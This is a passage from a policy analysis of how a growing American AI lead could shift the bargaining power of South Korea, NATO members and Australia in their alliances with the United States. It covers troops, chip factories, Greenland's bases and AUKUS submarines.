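South Korea's army of about 450,000 exists mainly to stop North Korea. It has shrunk by about a fifth in six years because fewer young men are reaching conscription age. Business Recorder's *South Korea President says he cannot stop US forces from redeploying weapons* (2026) gives the usual figure of about 28,500 American troops in the country. That figure probably includes rotating units that the Pentagon's count of 23,400 leaves out.

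American troops in South Korea have mostly prepared to defend that country, while those in Japan also watch the sea routes around Taiwan. In return, South Korea has sometimes fought for American aims elsewhere, as in Vietnam, where more than 300,000 South Koreans served. It contributes far less today. Seoul is considering whether to strengthen its anti-piracy naval unit near the Middle East, and moving the unit or expanding its area of operations would require a vote in parliament.

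Industry is the more valuable contribution now. South Korean companies make more than four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the country's shipyards are second only to China's. South Korean firms have overhauled American aircraft such as the F-16 since 1978 and recently began repairing American naval supply ships. General Xavier Brunson, who commands American forces in South Korea, said in his *Statement of General Xavier T. Brunson* (2026) to the Senate that this work could not replace American industry but would provide a useful reserve.

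Soldiers are the part of South Korea's contribution to the alliance that AI is most likely to replace. Robots and drones could hold much of the land border with North Korea, which is only about 150 miles long and has had minefields and fences for decades. South Korea will probably buy such machines anyway because it is short of recruits. Washington could also stop needing the South Korean army by deciding to do less on the peninsula.

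Some of South Korea's value comes from its location, which is fixed. Brunson told the Senate that the peninsula gives American forces a position inside the "first island chain", the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines that lies between China and the open ocean. He encourages people to look at a map with east at the top, where Korea appears at the centre of the region instead of its edge. He is asking for more forces there over the next five years. But the location is useful against China only if Seoul lets Washington use it for that purpose.

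### The interceptors that left

The war with Iran showed how little control Seoul has over the American forces it hosts. On 9 March 2026 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was moving Patriot and THAAD missile defences from South Korea to the Middle East. President Lee Jae Myung said the next day that his government had objected but could not "fully push through our position", DW reports. He later told his cabinet that the transfer would not seriously weaken deterrence against the North, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves Missile Defenses to Middle East*.

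Part of the alarm was unfounded. The six THAAD launchers had moved to an air base elsewhere in South Korea and were back at their usual site by June, according to The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026). In April, Brunson denied that any THAAD system had left the country, but he said that munitions were waiting to go and that radars had gone earlier, according to Defense News' *US did not move defense system from Korea, general says* (2026).

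In August the New York Times reported that Washington had moved hundreds of interceptors out of Asia, including some from South Korea, according to the Korean news site iNews24. An American official feared that the troops still in South Korea would be more vulnerable in a clash with North Korea.

Lee had reason to play down the danger, since he could not prevent the move and did not want to frighten voters or encourage Pyongyang. But if he was right, South Korea's strength makes it easier for Washington to take weapons away. AI could help if automated factories made interceptors plentiful, because the United States would not have to choose between protecting South Korea and the Gulf.

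### War with China, and who commands

American officials want "strategic flexibility", the freedom to use forces stationed in South Korea for other purposes, including a war over Taiwan. In March 2025, the Korea specialist Victor Cha expected Washington to press for it, according to The Asia Business Daily. Brunson told the Senate that the United States remained committed to its treaty with South Korea but that its forces "must remain flexible to meet global challenges".

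Seoul fears that the alliance could pull it into an American war. In 2006 it accepted the principle of flexibility, and Washington in turn said it respected South Korea's position that it would not be drawn into a regional conflict against its people's will. Neither side has explained what would happen if American aircraft took off from South Korea to attack Chinese ships. South Korea's reluctance is not unusual. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?*, based on a 2025 survey of foreign policy elites in 24 allied countries plus Israel and Taiwan, finds that allies are least willing to take on the roles Washington may most need from them.

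The two governments are also negotiating over wartime command. If war broke out now, an American general would lead both South Korean and American troops. The allies agreed in 2007 to transfer this command to South Korea by 2012, then postponed the transfer, and in 2014 replaced the date with conditions. A South Korean four-star general would take command once South Korea can lead combined operations, the allies can deal with the North's nuclear weapons and missiles, and the security situation is suitable.

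Lee's government wants to speed up the transfer of wartime operational control (OPCON). It hoped to complete the second of three tests and agree a target year by the end of 2026 (Bahk 2026, *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec*). Some American officials think North Korea's progress may require new standards. The allies finished their assessment for the second test during this year's military exercise but have not set a date, and they have postponed their annual defence meeting to early 2027 (Bahk 2026, *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*).

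Brunson wants South Korea to lead the defence against the North, with "critical but more limited" American help, yet Washington is reluctant to hurry the transfer of command to Seoul. One explanation is that Washington wants to hand over the work before it hands over control. AI could help it do that, because a South Korean commander who relied on American software to find targets and plan strikes would struggle to fight in a way that Washington opposed, even with formal command.

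Seoul is also seeking more independence. It has promised to raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP and has American support for building nuclear-powered submarines. Chanlett-Avery and Lee (2026) describe South Korea's president as keeping the alliance steady while trying to reduce overdependence on it. In the first half of 2026 he visited China, Japan, India and Vietnam, among other countries.

### America's brain and Korea's body

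Sung-han Kim, a former South Korean national security adviser, makes the most optimistic case for South Korea in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, a July 2026 analysis for CSIS. He argues that a lead of several months in models need not decide the contest with China, because the outcome depends on how quickly each country puts AI to work in its economy, and he thinks China is doing this fast. He compares the United States to the brain and South Korea to the body. In his view, South Korea can turn American inventions into working factories because it makes advanced memory, has strong manufacturing and digital networks, and builds nuclear power plants that could supply data centres with electricity.

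Kim recommends a permanent dialogue on AI, energy and chips, led jointly by the White House and the South Korean presidential office. He also wants a joint programme in robotics, shipbuilding and small nuclear reactors.

Kim's argument is persuasive if the race is close. South Korea uses more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, so it is a good place to find out what AI can do in a factory. But the United States would need South Korea's factories only until it had comparable ones of its own. If American AI learned how to run factories from its work in South Korea, American companies could use that knowledge in Ohio. Kim expects middle powers to matter more if neither the United States nor China dominates, which implies that they would matter less if one did.

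South Korea is already helping the United States build possible substitutes for South Korean factories. It has promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, including $150 billion in shipbuilding. Hanwha wants to raise output at its Philadelphia shipyard from fewer than two ships a year to as many as 20. SK hynix plans to open a plant in Indiana in 2028 to package memory chips. CNAS's *Invested Allies* recommends more such cooperation in chips, batteries, AI and shipbuilding to strengthen American industry. The investments give South Korean companies supporters in Washington, but they also bring forward the day when the United States can manage without factories in South Korea.

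### South Korea's bargain as the lead grows

If the United States leads by months, South Korea is in a strong position. American AI companies need its memory chips immediately, and no other country could supply enough. Seoul could ask for reliable access to models and a say in how Washington uses American forces on the peninsula. A promise that interceptors will stay would be harder to get, because Washington would want them wherever a war broke out.

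An American lead of several years would weaken South Korea's bargaining position. Machines could do much of the US Army's work, so the United States could cut its garrison there while keeping its nuclear guarantee and intelligence support. It might then keep troops in South Korea mainly for use against China, the purpose South Koreans like least. Seoul's remaining leverage would come from its factories and its consent to the use of the bases. The government would have to decide how much risk of war with China to accept in return for protection from North Korea.

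A decisive lead would leave South Korea with little that Washington needed. Protecting it could still be easy if the United States could stop a North Korean attack at almost no risk to itself. But South Korea would receive that protection as a favour, with little say over the terms.

### Soldiers, factories and islands

The table compares how the main contributions of the two countries would change in value to Washington.

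| Contribution | Lead of months | Lead of years | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's army | About the same as now | Much lower | Almost none |
| South Korea's memory chips and shipyards | Higher than now | High until American plants can replace them | Low once they do |
| Japan's islands | About the same as now | Higher, as launch sites | Depends on whether China can still retaliate |

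South Korea's army would probably lose value to the United States before its memory chip factories do, because better AI makes soldiers easier to replace but at first increases demand for the chips it runs on. Even once American companies decided to make these chips themselves, they would need several years to build the plants. Armed robots would also take time to build, but the United States could decide that South Korea should defend itself before they are ready.

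Japan's islands could stay valuable longer than both because American companies cannot build a substitute for them at home. The main threat to their value is that submarines firing cheap long-range missiles could do much of what launch sites on Yonaguni would do. China could also learn to destroy the sites faster than the allies could replace them. Even then, Washington would still want to keep the islands out of Chinese hands, as long as China was strong enough to use them.

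### No better protector

Le-Thu gives reason to think that neither alliance will break, even if both countries have less to bargain with. She writes that nearly every Asian government now doubts that Washington would keep its promises. Some take Trump's relative silence about Asian allies as a sign that he doesn't care enough to complain about them. Yet all the responses she describes point towards a stronger American role. Governments are arming themselves while working hard to keep the United States close, because they see no better way to deter China.

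Events of the past year support her view. Lee complained about the interceptors and then said that South Korea would manage. Japan is buying drones and satellites, but it is also buying American missiles and considering American AI for its headquarters. A weaker bargaining position could therefore lead to higher payments, fewer American soldiers and less say over how Washington uses the bases, even if both treaties remain in force.

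The political scientist Robert Kelly is less sure that this will last. He and Paul Poast argued in 2022 that allies would put up with far more mistreatment from Trump than most people expected. Kelly (2025), in *My Latest for Foreign Affairs*, now thinks they will eventually hedge, even if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. South Korea could do so without finding another protector, by building its own nuclear weapons. Roughly three-quarters of South Koreans favoured this in a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute in Seoul. Building them would risk sanctions and perhaps the alliance, so the public may be keener than any government would be.

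Le-Thu's argument also explains the allies' position better than Washington's. Japan and South Korea may have nowhere else to go, but that does not oblige the United States to keep protecting them. If a decisive lead meant that China could no longer threaten anyone, Tokyo and Seoul would need a protector much less, and they might have more reason to worry about the United States than about any other country.

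## What follows for NATO members and Australia

The United States has separate treaties with Japan and South Korea, but it makes the same promise to all 31 other members of NATO. Article 5 commits each member to answer an attack on another with such action "as it deems necessary". These allies vary in what they give Washington in return. Iceland has no army, Turkey controls the passage between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and Estonia has a border with Russia but little that the AI industry needs.

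The shared treaty also changes how Washington can bargain. The United States could leave NATO, but the treaty has no procedure for dropping a single member. Washington can still decide where to put its troops, so members compete for them. Cook reports in *'European Hunger Games'* (2026) that Vytautas Leškevičius, a former Lithuanian envoy to NATO, compared this rivalry to the Hunger Games.

### Places, factories and front lines

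Some NATO members matter to the United States mainly because of their location. Russian submarines sailing from the Arctic to the open Atlantic usually pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Turkey can close its straits to warships, as it did in 2022, and hosts an American radar that watches Iran. Britain also has bomber bases and a large intelligence service.

AI would replace many of the people who work in these places. Seabed sensors and uncrewed vessels could do much of the submarine hunting that aircrews do now, but they would need a nearby harbour for repairs, and AI cannot replace Turkey's legal right to close the straits. In 2006 the United States closed its base at Keflavík against Iceland's wishes, when Russia seemed to be no threat. About ten years later, American submarine-hunting aircraft were flying from there again.

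The United States now has more potential hosts in northern Europe. Finland, Sweden and Norway have signed defence agreements with it, and Sweden's agreement opened 17 bases or training areas to American forces, according to DW. These agreements give Washington what Krepinevich called layering, so no single Nordic government can stop an American operation by refusing. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought most of this about, and AI played no part.

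The Netherlands and Germany matter more for what they make. Dutch lithography machines and the German mirrors inside them would be hard to copy, though the United States could probably do it with a long lead in AI. A country needs decades to replace one industrial speciality with another. Sharinee Jagtiani, writing for the German Marshall Fund, traces the Dutch position back to 1984, when Philips spun off the lithography firm ASML, which did not have a monopoly on the most advanced machines until the 2010s. She thinks Washington should welcome allies with such specialities because they can share more of the burden. Germany also hosts the largest American garrison in Europe, so its location would keep some value even if its factories lost theirs.

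Poland and the Baltic states mainly offer a front line to defend. Poland spent more than 4% of its GDP on defence in 2025, the highest share in NATO. The three Baltic states have only about six million people in total. These countries' soldiers protect their own territory. Robots could do much of that work, but this would save the United States money only where Americans would otherwise have to fight.

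These countries may therefore have less to lose from AI than their weakness suggests. They never gave the United States much that a machine could replace. They need Americans to think they are worth defending, and drones that make an invasion of Lithuania easier to stop would reduce the burden of defending them. The danger for them is political, because a president who sees them only as a burden might take easier defense as a reason to leave the job to Europeans.

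### What Washington decided for other reasons

The Trump administration was already reducing America's role in Europe before anyone had a decisive lead in AI. Its National Security Strategy of December 2025 said that "the days of the United States propping up the entire world order like Atlas" were over, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's New Security Strategy Rages at Allies Instead of US Foes* (2025). The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) followed in January. Its four priorities are defending American territory and interests in the Western Hemisphere, deterring China, sharing more of the burden with allies, and rebuilding the American arms industry.

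That strategy gives Europe primary responsibility for its own conventional defence and plans a rapid handover, according to *US National Defense Strategy* (2026) by the Polish institute OSW. It also singles out "model allies", which spend what Washington thinks they should and do more in their own regions, as Arts explains in *The US National Defense Strategy*. The rewards for doing more include trade benefits, arms sales and technology sharing, according to the research group Beyond the Horizon. That technology would presumably include American AI models, so AI may become one of the rewards Washington can hand out or withhold, though it isn't the reason for the policy.

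The troop changes so far are modest. Defence officials said about 5,000 soldiers would leave Germany, after President Trump quarrelled with Chancellor Friedrich Merz over the Iran war. Cook reports that about 4,000 soldiers of an armoured brigade did not deploy to Poland in May as planned, and that several hundred from a long-range artillery battalion did not go to Germany. In June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe, according to CBS News' *Hegseth announces review of U.S. forces in Europe, blasts "shameful" NATO allies* (2026). The review was behind schedule at the start of December.

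In September the Pentagon's options reportedly included withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 US troops from Europe, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). Even the cut of about 5,000 that allies expected by November would leave about 75,000, slightly below the floor of 76,000 that Congress set in 2025. Großwald adds that Congress attached this floor to fiscal 2026 funding, which ended on 30 September, so whether it still applies depends on what Congress writes into later budgets. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes another floor more likely.

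The Straits Times reports that most of the cuts would fall on Germany, that the eastern flank would gain, and that countries bordering Russia have offered to pay some of the costs. Poland and Romania have argued for at least two years that they are the best hosts, and Estonia and Lithuania also competed with each other. Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, said in October that "the US is in Europe because it benefits the US".

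None of the reported reasons for these changes involves machines replacing soldiers. Americans were complaining about European defence spending long before today's AI. In 2011 Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, warned that NATO could face a dismal future if its European members did not spend more. The pledge to spend 5% of GDP by 2035 came from the same pressure and from fear of Russia. Stewart (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6* that allies feared in August that the review would punish governments that had not supported the war against Iran.

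If the United States gains a large AI lead and has 50,000 troops in Europe in 2030, the two facts may be unrelated. AI would more plausibly make an existing policy easier to carry out. If a government already wants to send fewer soldiers abroad, being able to leave drones behind will give it an answer for critics in Congress who ask what will deter Russia.

### Greenland, a place that Washington wanted to own

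Earlier sections treated location as an ally's safest contribution, because the United States can't manufacture a substitute for a place like Okinawa. Denmark's experience with Greenland is the strongest evidence that location is not always a safe contribution. Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom with 57,000 people, lies under the shortest path for missiles between Russia and much of the United States. The Pentagon's one remaining base there, Pituffik, has a radar that would detect them.

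The United States already had military access to Greenland. A 1951 agreement allowed it to "construct, install, maintain, and operate" military facilities there, as quoted in Fortune (2026). Since 2004 it has had to "consult with and inform" Denmark and Greenland before any significant change, and in January 2026 American officials wanted to remove any limits on their presence, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026). During the Cold War the United States had 17 installations and more than 10,000 people in Greenland, and it now has about 150 people there. Barsoe and Jeppesen's *Greenland welcomes US military pact but trust still shaky* (2026) describes the earlier presence, which makes it fairly clear that the United States chose to reduce it.

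Trump nevertheless demanded Greenland itself. He would not rule out force, threatened tariffs on eight European countries, and suggested that he might take the United States out of NATO (Sutherland, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, 2026). He withdrew the tariff threat in January after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, at Davos (AFP, *What we know about Trump's Greenland 'framework' deal*, 2026). Denmark's past loyalty had not protected it. It had sent more than 18,000 soldiers to Afghanistan and suffered one of the highest casualty rates per head in the coalition, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

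The three governments signed a settlement on 22 September 2026. Greenland's parliament approved it in early November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and Denmark's followed on 19 November. Percival (2026), in *Trump secures Greenland military deal*, lists the terms:

- The United States may open new facilities at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig and expand Pituffik.
- It gains a say over sensitive foreign investment in Greenland.
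- Countries outside NATO may not set up military facilities without the consent of all three governments.
- If Greenland becomes independent, it has to stay in NATO and take over the existing obligations.
- The agreement never expires, and changing it requires everyone's consent.

Denmark kept its sovereignty over Greenland, so the threats fell well short of their aim. But Washington could probably have had the two bases under the 1951 agreement. The new parts mostly restrict what Greenlanders and their future governments may do. They also provide the benefit of denial by keeping rivals out. Local people have received little in return so far. American forces must favour Greenlandic suppliers where possible, but Lars Erik Gabrielsen, the mayor of a northern municipality, said the deal brought "no money to our society", according to KSL's *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and US*.

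Need alone can't explain why Washington threatened Denmark and not, for example, Turkey, whose position is at least as valuable. In a rough model with invented units, a place is worth 10 to the United States whoever owns it. Keeping the owner content, through protection and consultation, costs 3. Taking the place by force or threat costs 8, mostly in lost trade and damage to other alliances, so Washington does better to bargain. If the cost of taking it falls to 2, Washington does better to coerce. The value of the place affects how much Washington wants it, but the choice between bargaining and coercion depends on the two costs.

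Greenland was easy to take because it has few people, Denmark is small and far away, and a radar station needs little help from its neighbours. The table shows how other contributions compare on these factors.

| Contribution | Could machines replace it? | Could Washington use it against the owner's will? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland's radar sites and airfields | Partly, with satellites | Largely |
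| Turkey's control of the straits | No | Only by fighting one of NATO's largest armies |
| Dutch lithography machines | Eventually | Not for long, because they need the maker's engineers and parts |
| Polish and Baltic troops | Largely | No |

AI could make a hostile local population matter less, because uncrewed radars and launch sites need fewer local workers. A decisive lead would also reduce the damage to Washington from coercing an ally, because the other allies whose trust it lost would have less to offer and no alternative partner. In January 2026 European governments could still threaten trade retaliation. These changes should worry Iceland, which has about 400,000 people and no army, more than Britain.

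The Greenland case is weak evidence about other presidents, since no other recent one threatened to take an ally's territory. But it shows that owning an irreplaceable place does not guarantee a country protection. According to Seldon of the trade site HSToday, the defence strategy also names Greenland and the Panama Canal as "key terrain", so American interest in Greenland may outlast Trump's own.

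### Australia's distance

Australia's problem is the opposite of Denmark's, because its main asset has been its distance from the fighting. It also has few soldiers for AI to replace. Its permanent forces number about 60,000, less than a seventh of South Korea's active troops. Its 1951 treaty with the United States is vaguer than NATO's, and commits each side to act to meet a common danger in accordance with its constitution.

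Australia offers the United States space for military training as well as the satellite station at Pine Gap. Up to 2,500 US Marines train around Darwin for about half of each year, and one of the ranges they use, Bradshaw, is nearly as big as Cyprus. Armed forces that rely on autonomous weapons will want large, remote ranges where they can fly drone swarms and jam radio signals without disturbing anyone. But the United States also has deserts, so the Australian ranges are more a convenience than a necessity. Australia's mines matter more. The Australian company Lynas is the largest producer of rare earths outside China, and Washington and Canberra agreed in October 2025 to invest jointly in critical minerals.

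Distance protects Australian bases. China's DF-26 missile can fly about 2,500 miles, far enough to reach Guam but not quite far enough to reach Darwin from Hainan, China's southernmost province. China's longer-range DF-27 could hit northern Australia, but China probably has far fewer of them. As missiles and drones get cheaper and more accurate, air bases in Okinawa and Guam will be harder to keep open.

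How much that helps Australia depends on the aircraft. Tindal, an air base south of Darwin that Australia and the United States are preparing for up to six B-52 bombers, is about 2,700 miles from Taiwan. Guam is about 1,700. At 500 miles an hour, the round trip takes about 11 hours from Tindal and 7 from Guam. If each bomber also needs ten hours on the ground, bombers at Tindal can make about 80% as many flights as bombers at Guam. Tindal would be the better bomber base once attacks closed Guam for more than about one day in five. Australia is too far away for drones with a range of 500 miles, or for fighters without many tankers.

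Australia can thus replace some of what Guam does but little of what Luzon or Yonaguni does. Its distance from China also helps most when the American lead is small. If the lead grew until American defences could reliably protect Guam, bombers would have less reason to fly from Tindal, and if China could no longer attack any base, distance would offer no advantage.

### Submarines without crews

Through AUKUS, the pact it announced with Britain and the United States in 2021, Australia is trying to offer the United States more than a place to base aircraft. Under a 2023 plan, the United States would sell Australia three nuclear-powered Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, with an option on two more. Australia would later build its own submarines in Adelaide to a British design. The Australian government estimated that the programme would cost A$268 billion to A$368 billion over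 about three decades.

In return, Australia is paying $3 billion towards American shipyards and opening HMAS Stirling, its naval base near Perth, to up to four American submarines and one British one from 2027. In a straight line, Perth is about half as far from the South China Sea as Pearl Harbor is, so a submarine based at Stirling can spend more of its time where the US Navy wants it.

The sale is the harder part. American yards have recently built about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year but would need to build about 2.3 to supply both navies. By selling three, Washington would give up two and a half years of current output to an ally that has not promised to use the submarines in a war over Taiwan.

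Uncrewed submarines weaken Australia's case for buying crewed ones under AUKUS. In September 2025 Australia ordered dozens of Ghost Sharks, large uncrewed submarines from the American company Anduril, for A$1.7 billion, less than half a percent of the upper cost estimate for AUKUS. They could lay mines, watch the straits through Indonesia and threaten ships approaching Australia. If Australia's aim is self-defence, a few hundred of them might be able to do much of what eight crewed submarines would do.

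Small uncrewed submarines can't yet hunt Chinese ships and submarines far from Australia, as Washington wants. At five knots, a plausible speed for a vehicle running on batteries, the 2,500 nautical miles from Perth to the South China Sea take about three weeks. A Virginia-class submarine at 20 knots needs five days and arrives with many more weapons. The small ones would have to start from somewhere closer or from a larger ship, which would benefit the Philippines more than Australia.

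Better AI might also make the crewed submarines easier to find. If Aschenbrenner is right about sensors, boats that Australia receives in the 2040s could be obsolete for much of their service. Fearon doubts that an enemy could find every missile submarine, but this is less reassuring for attack submarines, which have to approach their targets. An enemy also gains something by finding even one attack submarine. Australia would be wise to treat the port as the lasting part of AUKUS, because American submarines, with or without crews, will need somewhere to repair and rearm on that side of the Pacific for as long as China is a serious opponent.

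Without the submarines, though, Australia would mostly be a host. It would risk being attacked without having much say in how others used the base, a position Japan is already in. Australia is also sending money to American shipyards now for submarines that a future president has to agree to hand over, which is the commitment problem that Forethought described.

Le-Thu notes that the Pentagon has dropped "Indo" from the name of its Indo-Pacific Command and reads this as part of a turn away from the region. A name is weak evidence, but the change could matter to Australia because its Stirling naval base faces the Indian Ocean.

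### The bargains as the lead grows

The table gives each group's bargaining position with Washington. It assumes that American policy otherwise stays as it is.

| Main contribution | Lead of months | Lead of years | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in NATO | Strong | Strong on access, weaker on consultation | Weak, and small owners are open to coercion |
| European industry | Strong | Fades as American factories catch up | Weak |
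| NATO's front line | Weak, as now | Still weak, but protection costs less | Weak, with little left to fear from Russia |
| Australia's bases and port | Strong, because distance matters most | Strong for the port, weaker for the air bases | Weak, apart from minerals |

Most of the bargaining would happen in the middle column. Turkey, Britain and Australia could expect the United States to keep wanting access but to ask for better terms, such as fewer conditions and longer leases. The Netherlands and Germany should use their bargaining position while it lasts to win concessions that Washington would find hard to take back. Poland and the Baltic states have little to offer in exchange. Their best course is to make themselves so hard to invade that others need to do little to protect them, which they are already doing because they fear Russia.

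The last column depends on Russia's nuclear weapons. If Moscow could still retaliate against American cities, the United States would continue to have some need for Greenland's radar, British and Turkish bases, and perhaps American soldiers in Poland as evidence of its commitment.

### How an ally could tell

American troop numbers are a poor sign that AI is weakening the bargain, because many other things affect them. What replaces the troops is more informative. If an uncrewed force under American officers replaced a brigade in Poland, Washington would be replacing soldiers with machines. If nothing replaced the brigade, the cause would more likely be the older American wish to leave Europe's defence to Europeans.

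An American general has commanded NATO's forces since 1951, and American nuclear bombs are still at bases in several European countries. Giving up the command or bringing the bombs home would matter more than withdrawing 5,000 soldiers, because it would weaken the American promise to defend allies.

Members that offer bases or airspace can use the Pentagon's questions to judge whether it still needs them. Its 2026 questionnaire asked allies what conditions they would set on access, according to an American military official whom Cook quotes. Asking about conditions implies that Washington still expects to need permission. Allies should worry if it stops asking because it no longer wants the bases, or if it starts demanding permanent rights, as it did in Greenland. An ally could ask for more in return for permanent rights, but it would have nothing to bargain with if Washington no longer wanted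 its bases.

In industry, the sign to watch for would be the United States no longer caring whether Dutch chipmaking machines reach China. Allies' own behaviour could also be a sign. Dumbacher points to France and Britain's agreement to cooperate on nuclear weapons to deter Russia, a step one would expect from governments preparing for a weaker American guarantee. However, they might expect it to weaken because of a president rather than because of AI.

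Australia's clearest sign of whether Washington still needs it should come by the early 2030s, when the United States is due to sell it the first Virginia-class submarine. Before the sale, American law requires the president to certify that it will not weaken the US Navy. If the president refused and also cancelled the stationing of submarines at Stirling, that would mean Washington no longer valued Australia's location. A refusal with an offer to station more American submarines there would mean Washington still wanted the port but no longer wanted a partner with submarines of its own.
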